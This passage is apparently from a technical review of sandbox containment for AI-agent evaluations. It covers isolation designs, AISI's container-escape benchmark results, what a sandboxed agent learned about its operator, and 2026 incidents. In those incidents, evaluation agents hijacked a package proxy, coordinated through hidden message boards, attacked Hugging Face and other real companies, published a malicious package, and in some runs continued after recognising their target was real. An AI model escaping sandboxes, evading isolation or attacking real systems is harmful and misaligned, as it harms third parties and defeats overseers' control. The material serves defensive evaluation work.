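
Each sandbox now has its own secret token, which every call except a health check must include. An inbound guard also accepts connections only from the trainer's pods and the machine that hosts the sandbox. Separate containers install both guards during start-up, and the container that runs the agent's code can't change them. The median creation time rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds with both guards on.

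In the other failure, a live check found that all six test sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access could reach the internet. The label did not block traffic itself. Only a patched version of Sandman's software installed the rules that did, and a different version had created these six. Another 2,540 sandboxes with the same label did have the rules, so checking labels alone would not have revealed the problem. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rules.

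Pods without the outbound guard can still contact the cloud provider's *metadata service*, which gives programs on a machine temporary credentials for the owner's account. The team confirmed that such a pod could obtain an access token for the service, but chose not to try to get the credentials.

The agent's code also runs as root in an ordinary container, with no system-call filter, and shares the kernel with other pods on the machine. Giving each sandbox its own microVM would require physical servers or virtual machines that can run other virtual machines. gVisor supports only part of the packet filter that the outbound guard depends on, so adopting it might improve kernel isolation but weaken the guard. Yan and colleagues don't claim that Sandman protects a sandbox from a malicious neighbour.

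An agent can do damage through a shared kernel without being malicious. Huang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent on DSec searched every file on the system for a piece of text. The search read a special file that exposes kernel data, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. DSec runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash like this should stop the other containers in the same virtual machine but not the whole server. Sandman has no virtual machine layer between a container and the kernel of the machine it runs on.

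### Idle sandboxes and preempted GPU jobs

In a sample from two of Amazon's campaigns, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model. Sandman keeps each sandbox's processors and memory reserved even while it waits. In another sample, sandboxes used on average only 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory that they had requested. Amazon can afford the unused capacity because its sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs that train the model.

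Sandboxes may account for a different share of the cost for evaluators who only pay for a model's replies. When Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 that need no GPU, processors and memory for the sandboxes made up between 16% and 74% of the total cost. The share was highest for GPT-6 Luna.

DSec saves money by *overcommitting*, which means allocating sandboxes more total capacity than the machine has. It has run as many as 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. In one DeepSeek test of the resulting interference, background work using half of a machine's capacity made each step of a chess program take 45.2% longer. Scheduling rules that give the chess program priority and keep background work off its physical processor cores reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. Li and colleagues compared benchmark rewards under reserved and overcommitted resources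 and found that some were higher with overcommitting and others were lower. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but evaluators can't assume that overcommitting only lowers scores.

DeepSeek also has to manage idle sandboxes because it routinely *preempts* GPU training jobs, interrupting them so that others can use the hardware. An agent may be hours into a task when this happens. In earlier versions, the program that ran the agent was part of the GPU job and stopped with it, while the sandbox survived. To recover, the system replayed a log of the agent's commands and reused the recorded results. It didn't run the commands again because some would have had a different effect the second time.

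DeepSeek has since moved the agent program out of the GPU job and onto DSec. When the GPU job returns, it reconnects to an agent whose files, processes and history are still in place. In the meantime, the training software asks DSec to pause the sandboxes so that they don't hold memory for nothing. The two main kinds of sandbox need different methods:

- For a container, DSec freezes all its processes and pushes their memory out to disk. To resume, it starts reading the memory back and then unfreezes the processes.
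- For a microVM, DSec saves the memory and execution state in a snapshot and ends the microVM's process. To resume, it starts a new process from the snapshot.

Any new command to a paused sandbox resumes it. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate this part of DSec, so they give no figures for how long resuming takes, how much memory pausing frees or how often it fails.

Sandman's cleanup rule conflicts with this kind of recovery. Kubernetes deletes the sandboxes along with the trainer's pod, so a dead trainer can't leave thousands of them running. But if a preemption deletes that pod, the agents' unfinished work is lost too. DSec keeps the work and has to rely on explicit stop requests and lifetime limits to remove sandboxes whose trainer never comes back.

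In an evaluation, a pause could distort the result unless the harness allows for it. The clock on the agent's time limit should stop during the pause, as it should while another agent has exclusive use of a GPU. The first command after a pause may also run slowly while the container's memory is read back from disk, which would make any timing of that command inaccurate. TideSand, the sandbox system that Li and colleagues built, swaps out idle memory in a similar way but restores it before the next command starts, so the measurement excludes the delay. Connections to outside services may time out during a long pause, and the agent could mistake this for a bug in its own code.

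DSec's method handles ordinary memory, and Huang and colleagues don't describe how to pause a sandbox that holds a model in GPU memory. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes an arrangement better suited to agents that train models, in which the agent works in a long-lived sandbox and launches training as separate GPU jobs. When production work needs the GPUs, the cluster can preempt those jobs without stopping the agent, and the agent's files and experiment history remain when the GPUs become available again.

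## How the UK AI Security Institute tests the host boundary

Sandman's containers, like ordinary ones, share the host machine's kernel. An agent that escapes its container may reach the host's files and the other runs on the machine. AISI has published guidance on how strong the boundary between container and host should be, and has tested how often agents get through it.

### The protocol's axes and the toolkit

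AISI released its sandboxing protocol in August 2025, together with the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit. The protocol treats tooling, host and network isolation as separate choices. An agent that trains a classifier from supplied files needs to execute code but doesn't need network access, while an agent that reads documentation online needs both. Strict isolation in one area doesn't make up for loose isolation in another. The news site CyberScoop reported that agents in AISI's live-internet cyber tests took malicious actions without needing to escape their sandboxes, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

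AISI's announcement names the axes but doesn't list fixed levels on each. Its general rule is that sandboxes should be more secure for more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations. The person accountable for an evaluation and its technical lead decide case by case. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to its evaluation infrastructure, follows the same principle of matching containment to risk.

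The toolkit has three plugins. AISI describes each by the work it suits, and the last column adds the host boundary that it normally provides:

| Plugin | Suggested use | Boundary between agent and host |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | Getting started, and tasks with several containers | The host's shared kernel |
| Kubernetes | More complex environments that grow and shrink with demand | The host's shared kernel, unless the cluster uses a stronger runtime |
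| Proxmox | High-risk evaluations | A virtual machine with its own kernel |

The plugins differ mainly in how they isolate the host. An evaluator can allow or block network access with any of them, so moving from Docker to Proxmox doesn't by itself restrict what the agent can contact.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses fixed isolation levels in Hawk, the platform it built on Inspect. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, a sandbox at the *standard* level is usually an ordinary container, and each task sets its own network access. At the *strict* level, containers run without special privileges, behind gVisor or a microVM, and can reach only the destinations the evaluator has listed. If Hawk can't apply one of these controls, it rejects the run instead of starting a weaker sandbox.

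Hawk's strict level covers the host and network axes but may leave the tooling axis open to search tools that run on the model provider's servers. Hawk can reject requests for these tools only if the administrator has turned on that restriction and the evaluator uses restricted credentials. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

With fixed levels, evaluators don't have to argue over every case and are less likely to forget a setting. However, the levels also bundle settings that an evaluator may want to choose separately. Hawk therefore lets an evaluator request gVisor or a microVM at the standard level too, which strengthens the kernel boundary without changing the task's own network settings.

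### A numerical scale of strength

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an undated post by a software developer, scores sandbox products from 0 to 4 according to how hard their protections are to bypass:

| Score | Kind of protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A program can simply ignore it |
| 2 | Software enforces it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and the program can't undo it |
| 4 | The thing an attacker would target doesn't exist in the sandbox |

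Each product gets a separate score on each of seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of destructive actions, and logging. AISI's host axis roughly covers compute isolation and files. Its axes don't separately cover resource limits, credentials or logging, so the taxonomy is a useful checklist for what the protocol might leave out.

For example, the cloud service E2B scores 4 for compute isolation because it runs agents in Firecracker microVMs. It scores only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets from environment variables. The post describes the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable credentials as a "false sense of security". An agent in such a sandbox can misuse an account without attacking the host.

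The scores describe the kind of mechanism, not how well a particular installation resists attack. By the definition above, kernel-enforced protection scores 3 even if the kernel has a known, unpatched flaw. A combination of products gets the higher of their scores on each layer, which can be too generous. For example, adding a product that manages credentials helps little if the evaluator still leaves secrets in environment variables. The developer has marked the taxonomy as version 1.0, pending community review.

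### A container inside a virtual machine

Testing whether agents can escape is a different exercise from scoring mechanisms, and it is risky if they succeed. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, present SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that a team from AISI and the University of Oxford designed to contain successful escapes. Each of its 18 tasks has a deliberate weakness, either a misconfiguration or a flaw that security researchers have already documented:

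| Layer | Misconfigurations | Known flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (software that manages containers across machines) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Runtime (software that starts and runs containers) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Kernel | 1 | 5 | 6 |

For each run, Inspect starts a virtual machine, places a secret string in its file system, and starts a container inside the virtual machine. The agent's commands run in the container, so an agent that submits the exact string must have escaped it. The agent is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities and forms a separate boundary protecting AISI's systems.

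The agent has a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and an internet connection but no search tool. It is told to escape, but not which weakness to exploit. Nobody monitors the container during the run, so the agent has no need to hide its actions. The benchmark measures whether an agent can escape when asked, and gives no evidence about whether it would try unprompted.

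During development, models found four routes that the team had not intended. Two relied on default login settings in the virtual machine, and the other two used a known kernel flaw other than the one under test. Marchand and colleagues closed these routes and checked the transcripts of successful runs for others. The team specialises in sandbox security, so evaluators with less experience should expect to leave such openings too.

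### Success rates in March 2026

AISI announced the first results on 23 March 2026 in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*. Each model made five runs at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run. The overall success rates included these:

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
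| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The uncertainty is roughly ±7 to 10 points, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are indistinguishable here, but the gap between them and the smaller models is real.

An expert had rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long each would take a security professional, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of their runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its 90 runs overall, or 44 runs. Of those, 14 were at level 3, which implies that it succeeded in all 30 of its runs at the six easiest tasks.

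The six easiest tasks all involve misconfigurations that a professional would exploit in half an hour or less. AISI notes that these mistakes easily arise in improvised evaluation harnesses. Evaluators can prevent them by configuring containers carefully. Most of the harder tasks involve known flaws, which require prompt security updates. Inspect's start-up checks confirm that Docker has the features Inspect needs, but they do not check for missing security updates.

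GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training might have weakened its skills as an agent. Its score may also partly reflect unwillingness. Their transcript analysis found that GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and that about 46% of all its runs contained language resembling a refusal. A different prompt could make the model more willing, so its unwillingness would be a poor reason to trust a weak container.

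Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This held for the tasks as a group, but an agent may be unable to exploit a particular weakness until its budget is large enough. A run without an escape at 100,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that the container will hold at a million. Many runs cost about $1, well below the model budgets of the research agents in ResearchGym.

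The risk of an escape also depends on the number of runs, so a boundary that holds in a small pilot may still fail during a full benchmark. If each run has an independent 1% chance of an escape, an evaluation with 300 runs has about a 95% chance of at least one.

### Later models and crashed sandboxes

Newer models soon made the first results out of date. Marchand and colleagues revised their paper to add four models, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. The last column assumes that each model made all 90 planned runs:

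| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs with a crashed sandbox | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five runs. AISI's March statement that no model had solved the hardest scenarios was out of date within weeks.

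Marchand and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's 100% with Opus 4.5's 56%, but the 100% is the share of tasks solved at least once, while they describe the 56% as a share of runs. Their earlier results put Opus 4.5's share of successful runs at 49%, so the fairer comparison is with Mythos Preview's 84% of runs. Some of that improvement could still come from the larger token budget rather than the model.

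The longer runs also revealed that agents sometimes crashed their own sandbox while attempting an exploit and could then issue no further commands, which the first experiment had missed. The median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript. On the harder tasks, success stopped rising as the token budget grew. Crashes caused much of this plateau, so it doesn't show that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

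Marchand and colleagues count a crashed run as a failure, because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the agent's access. That makes sense for counting escapes, but on a shared machine a crash can itself breach containment. Some of the kernel exploits made the whole virtual machine unresponsive, which, like the kernel crash on DSec, could stop other runs that share the kernel.

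Mythos Preview already solves every public task, so the public benchmark can measure little further progress. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. The public results also don't measure how well an up-to-date, correctly configured container would prevent an escape, because every task contains a deliberate weakness. Finding a new flaw is harder than using a documented one, but an evaluator can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported.

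A second boundary limits the damage from such a flaw. Marchand and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. They also advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

### What an agent learned about its operator

A sandbox can also leak information while keeping the agent inside. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (20 April 2026), researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, inside a sandbox on the institute's own research platform. They asked it to find out whatever it could about its deployment and the reasons for it. Initially they blocked all outside connections except those through internal proxies, which passed the agent's requests to language models.

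| What the agent learned | Where it found the information |
|---|---|
| AISI's name | Domain names in network settings and security certificates |
| An employee's full name | A username in the container's DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and version strings |
| How AISI routes and authenticates model requests | The agent's own configuration files |
| A timeline of AISI's research | The names of over 1,000 fine-tuned models, which came back from a single request |

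Nothing in this list seems to require a connection beyond the proxies, so blocking outside traffic wouldn't have kept it from the agent.

After each round, AISI tried to remove the clues, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. When AISI hid its internal addresses behind another proxy, the agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to external services and identified AISI from their certificates. That result depended on outside access, which the initial rules had blocked, so it doesn't show what an agent could learn with the network closed.

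Knowing the operator's name doesn't help an agent train a more accurate classifier, so finding it wouldn't count as leakage in that kind of test. Such information matters more when a test depends on the agent not knowing that it is being tested. OpenClaw worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and an agent that knows this might behave better than usual or deliberately underperform. However, OpenClaw was looking for clues because its prompt told it to, and AISI doesn't report that the knowledge changed its behaviour. The study shows that the information was available, but not that it distorts scores.

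Removing every clue may not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue. Evaluators can more easily protect specific secrets, such as employees' names and internal addresses. This is worth doing before giving an agent internet access, because the agent could include those details in requests to services the evaluators don't control.

If agents have to fine-tune a model as their task, and a shared model service lists and serves models from earlier runs, an agent could submit or query another run's model instead of training its own. The service should therefore show each run only the models it needs.

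Information about the environment might also make an escape easier. In one SandboxEscapeBench experiment, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness the container had. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, both succeeded much sooner. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Software versions and configuration details would be vaguer hints, but they could still narrow an agent's search for a weakness.

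Where the agent program runs affects how much the agent can find. OpenClaw ran inside the sandbox, so its configuration and its route to the models were there too, although AISI gave it only dummy API keys. Hawk, like Inspect itself, calls the model from outside the sandbox, which keeps model credentials out of the agent's reach and avoids exposing a list of models through the sandbox's own connection. This would not hide hardware identifiers or a username in the DNS settings.

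### The cost of gVisor and microVMs

A stronger kernel boundary can change how a task runs. METR documents how the options in Hawk differ. They include two kinds of microVM, Kata and Nitro Sandboxes (which use Amazon's virtualization system).

| Option | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Main costs for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The machine's own | None |
| gVisor | A user-space kernel | Some Linux features are missing |
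| Nitro Sandbox | Its own, in a microVM | Fixed processor, memory and disk sizes; browsers' built-in sandboxes fail |
| Kata | Its own, in a microVM | A limit on data transfer; slower program starts on restricted networks |

The fixed sizes affect the memory settings that Anthropic studied on Terminal-Bench. A Nitro Sandbox's memory size is the task's hard limit, or its guaranteed allocation if the task sets no limit, and the sandbox can't exceed that size even briefly. An evaluator who moves a task from containers to a Nitro Sandbox without setting a limit could therefore cause memory failures that didn't occur in the containers.

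Kata has a different memory problem, because the host counts its cache of the virtual machine's disk toward the memory limit. Heavy disk use can push the total over the limit and get the whole virtual machine killed. An agent that reads a large training dataset could therefore lose its sandbox even though its program stayed within the limit.

Hawk also ends a Kata virtual machine once it has moved about 8 GiB of data in and out. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so an agent couldn't download one during a run. METR recommends putting large datasets and model weights into the container image beforehand. The first sandbox may then take a few minutes to start on a machine that hasn't used the image before.

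Starting programs can be much slower too. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another started about 35 per second on Kata's most restricted network, compared with about 410 on its open network. At those rates, a build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would spend almost five minutes starting them instead of 24 seconds. On the restricted networks, each program waits until Hawk has recorded its start. The microVM isn't the cause, because both rates come from the same kind of virtual machine. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once, so serial builds are slowed most.

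This overhead could change an agent's score under a time limit, so evaluators comparing models should use the same boundary for all of them. Most tasks run at Hawk's strict level without changes, according to METR, and the stronger boundary adds little overhead for those tasks.

Tests of a gVisor sandbox are easy to misread because some system interfaces that an ordinary container locks down appear open inside gVisor. These interfaces are imitations, and changing them does not affect the host. METR therefore advises judging an escape test by whether the agent reached the host. SandboxEscapeBench meets this standard because the agent succeeds only by obtaining a string that exists only outside the container.

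### GPU access leaves fewer choices

A container with a GPU can't use any of this protection in Hawk, because neither gVisor nor Hawk's microVMs can pass a GPU through. Hawk rejects GPU tasks at the strict level unless the evaluator makes an explicit exception. With the exception, the GPU container runs directly on the host machine's kernel but keeps the strict level's limits on privileges and network access. Any other containers in the sandbox keep their stronger boundary.

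Agents that train models or optimize GPU code therefore get Hawk's weakest host boundary, the kind that agents escaped in SandboxEscapeBench. This limitation is specific to Hawk, and other platforms may be able to attach a GPU to a virtual machine. But it affects the evaluations that most need long runs, large libraries and freedom to execute code.

Splitting the work between containers helps only a little. An evaluator could have the agent read files and edit code behind gVisor and use the GPU container only for training, but the agent would still write the training program and could put an attack in it. For the split to help much, the GPU container would have to accept something narrower than arbitrary code, such as a list of settings for a fixed training script. Few machine-learning tasks could be done under that restriction.

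For untrusted code on a GPU, METR recommends blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval for actions, or using dedicated infrastructure. Dedicated infrastructure reduces the harm from an escape because the agent would reach a machine with no other runs on it. An evaluator can rent a whole virtual machine with a GPU and run the container inside it, which is similar to the nested design of SandboxEscapeBench. After the run, the evaluator can delete the machine and anything the agent left on it.

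However, runs can no longer share the GPU. This wastes most of the GPU's time when agents write GPU code, but much less when they train models for hours.

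## How evaluations reached the internet in 2026

A strong boundary between a container and its host doesn't limit what an agent can do over the connections that the evaluator permits. Between April and July 2026, agents in three groups of cybersecurity evaluations used the internet to attack real organisations, or to try to. The network arrangement was different each time:

| Evaluations | Network the evaluator intended | How agents got online | Time until the evaluator noticed |
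|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | A package proxy only | Through the proxy, after compromising it | 11 days (8 to 19 July), with earlier episodes from May |
| Tests by the contractor Irregular | No internet | Over an ordinary open connection | About 12 to 16 weeks in Anthropic's case |
| AISI's tests | Open internet | As intended | Up to three days (25 to 28 July) |

These agents were instructed to attack something, and they ran without the filters that normally stop models from helping with attacks. An agent that trains classifiers has much less reason to break into a server. But the trouble at OpenAI began with ordinary office and science tasks, and evaluations of machine-learning agents also depend on package proxies, shared credentials and network settings that someone has to set up correctly.

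### A package proxy with its own internet connection

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment that gave each run its own container and set network rules separately for each kind of work. Some containers were meant to have no internet access, while others could fetch pages through a centrally controlled cache. Containers installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that supplies packages so that containers don't have to connect to public registries themselves.

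The July evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack on software with a known flaw. From 8 July, agents compromised the package proxy and used its connection to reach the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

An allowlist limits which destinations a sandbox can contact, but not what those destinations can contact. Suppose the only entry is the package proxy. As long as the proxy works as designed, an agent can use it only to get packages. But if the agent can make it send other requests, the sandbox can in effect reach everything the proxy can. If the proxy is allowed to connect to any address, the allowlist then protects no better than an open network.

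To find out what a sandbox can reach, an evaluator has to list the permitted services, add whatever each of them can contact, and repeat until nothing new turns up. An agent can use some of these indirect routes without breaking into anything, for example by calling a model provider's API that can run web searches.

Restricting the proxy's own egress shortens the chain. If the proxy can reach only three package registries, an agent that takes it over can reach only those three. A firewall outside the proxy has to enforce this limit, because an agent in control of the proxy could change any setting stored on it. The firewall should also distinguish downloading from publishing where it can, since public registries accept uploads.

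A mirror that the evaluator fills in advance and that has no outside connection is safer still, but an agent can't install a package that is missing from it. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now allows its high-risk workloads to use only a cached internet service, and technical controls are supposed to block every other route to the internet, direct or indirect.

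The incident supports putting network rules outside the sandbox, because those rules held after the host boundary had failed. On 9 July, an agent gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it when it then tried to connect to the internet. The agent got out only through a gap in the proxy, a service that the controls allowed.

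### Warnings from May onwards

Agents had been misusing the proxy for two months before the Hugging Face attack. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet whose instructions linked to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent's container couldn't reach the files. The agent tried to get online through the proxy and failed. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't download. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the proxy asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own.

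Blocking the network can lead agents to try to get past the sandbox's boundary if their tasks depend on something outside it. Before blocking network access, an evaluator should check that every task can be solved without it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
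| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An administrator-level compromise of the proxy, discovered after an outage | Staff took the proxy offline, removed its shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known flaws |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the proxy's access rights | Staff stopped ExploitGym and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

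Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again through a different flaw. The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, but the evaluations still used a proxy that could reach the internet. A firewall around the proxy would have helped against the next flaw too, because it doesn't depend on knowing the flaw.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It believes the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made this judgement after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. Faster alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the person who received the June alert let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that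 a severe alert is false.

### Runs that exchanged messages

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a message board on the proxy and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

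Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but these were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the communication is also missing from their data. The counts are therefore approximate, though the scale isn't in doubt.

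Each agent had its own sandbox, but all of them used the same proxy, which didn't keep their activity separate. An agent could see which packages others were fetching even before anyone had posted a message. Posting required only the permissions that an agent needs to install packages. A proxy with no security flaws and no internet connection could also have carried the messages, so restricting the proxy's egress would not have solved this problem.

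The agents cooperated closely. Some agents with the same task formed teams, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to learn something for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an effort to find out how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. In either case, the agents wanted information that the test was supposed to withhold.

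Communication between runs is a problem for the statistics even if no agent does anything harmful. Evaluators usually treat each run as a separate sample of what a model can do. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs give only as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100 / 10.9, or about nine. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error grows from 5 percentage points to about 17. More runs barely help, because even 1,000 of them would be worth fewer than ten independent ones. (The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real correlation could be higher or lower.)

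The average success rate also changes meaning when agents can affect each other's attempts. If one agent discovers a shortcut and 50 others copy it, the evaluator records 51 successes from one discovery. A model working alone might have found the shortcut once in 51 attempts. An agent that sacrifices its own attempt for the group lowers its own score. The measured success rate therefore depends on how many agents were running at the same time.

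Discarding the runs in which agents communicated doesn't fully correct the result, because those runs aren't a random sample. ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Suppose an evaluation has 80 runs on solvable tasks, of which 48 succeed, and 20 runs on impossible ones. The success rate is 48%. If the evaluator discards ten of the impossible runs because the agents communicated, the rate rises to 53%, although no agent did better. It would be fairer to drop the same tasks for every model, or to repeat the evaluation with the runs isolated from each other.

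Separating runs properly is difficult. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential that agents had used to leave files on the proxy. Agents then set up a new message board by putting messages into the names of folders in a proxy's cache. Evaluators therefore can't rely on blocking uploads, because even a request for a package can leave a trace that carries a message. They have to make these traces invisible to other runs.

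The simplest solution is a separate proxy for each run, which requires extra memory and repeated downloads. A shared mirror would use less of both and should also work if it is read-only and doesn't reveal one run's requests to another. The evaluator can test for such leaks by requesting a package with an invented name from one sandbox and then searching for that name from a second one.

A shared proxy can also carry altered files from one run to another. Starting on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted benchmark image in the proxy's cache with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, later runs could have started in an environment built by an earlier agent. Pinning images by digest, which AISI recommends for other reasons, should expose this kind of substitution.

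### Machines that were online by mistake

Irregular is a security company that tests models for several AI developers. It builds *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden string. Some of the machines in its exercises could reach the internet, although the agents were told there was no internet access.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that had broken into real systems:

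| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. The agents took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. |
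| An internal research model | 1 | The agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |

None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox. Most of the time they mistook the real systems for part of the simulation, an understandable error for a model that has been told it is offline. But in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model continued after recognizing that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not.

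Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the reviewed runs had a working connection, so this figure isn't the probability that an agent will attack someone when it gets online by accident. If only 100 runs had one, the rate among them would be 6%.

Anthropic noticed the problem on 23 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest incidents in April. The fault may be older, since it became visible only when an agent did damage. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the fault sooner by testing the network before the evaluations, watching the logs during them, or reading the transcripts more carefully afterwards.

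A later review covered far more material. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases the review found came from evaluations by the same partner, which suggests that the weakness was in that partner's environment rather than throughout Anthropic's testing.

Other developers also used Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise. The agents were again told in their instructions that there was no internet access, and a fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI had learned of the attack from Irregular on 29 July.

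Meta's case is less well documented. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta confirmed that a configuration error by its evaluator had connected its Muse Spark 1.1 model to the internet and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta did not confirm a press report that the model had also changed that company's internal systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* names Irregular as the evaluator.

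The full extent of the fault remains unclear. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all of the disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario and says it fixed the issue before the first disclosure. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. The two accounts may be compatible if by "scenario" Irregular means an environment shared by several exercises. The Record notes that Irregular described the number of incidents only in terms such as "several" and "a handful".

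### Probes from inside and a record for each run

The simple check that would have suited AutoResearchEval, trying to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox, could probably have revealed Irregular's fault in April. The evaluator should stop the evaluation if this probe succeeds, and some details determine how much it can detect:

- It should run on every machine that the agent might control. Anthropic attributes the open connection to machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise, so a probe in the agent's own container might have missed it.
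- It should try a numerical address as well as a name. A lookup can fail because of a DNS block even though the connection itself is open.
- The outside server should belong to the evaluator. Its log will then show whether a message arrived, even if the reply never got back to the sandbox.
- It should run at the start of every run, because a later change to the configuration can reopen a network that was closed during set-up.

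Such a probe only tests direct connections. In OpenAI's July evaluation, it would have correctly reported a closed network, because the containers had no direct route to the internet. Someone would have had to attack the proxy on purpose to find its weakness. OpenAI now plans to have its own models regularly test its research environments this way.

Monitoring is also easier in a closed network. If no traffic should leave, any outgoing connection can trigger an alarm, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the connection looks suspicious.

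A written record of each run's network configuration would help avoid misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular. It should include the intended access, the allowlist, the version of the firewall rules, the services that the run shares with others, and the information about the network in the agent's prompt. The probe result should go in a separate field because an intended setting may not be in force, as with Sandman's mislabelled sandboxes.

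With such a record, a simple automatic comparison could have flagged any run whose prompt ruled out internet access but whose probe connected. The later review would also have been much easier, because Anthropic could have started with the runs in which the probe connected instead of searching 141,006 transcripts for signs of outside access.

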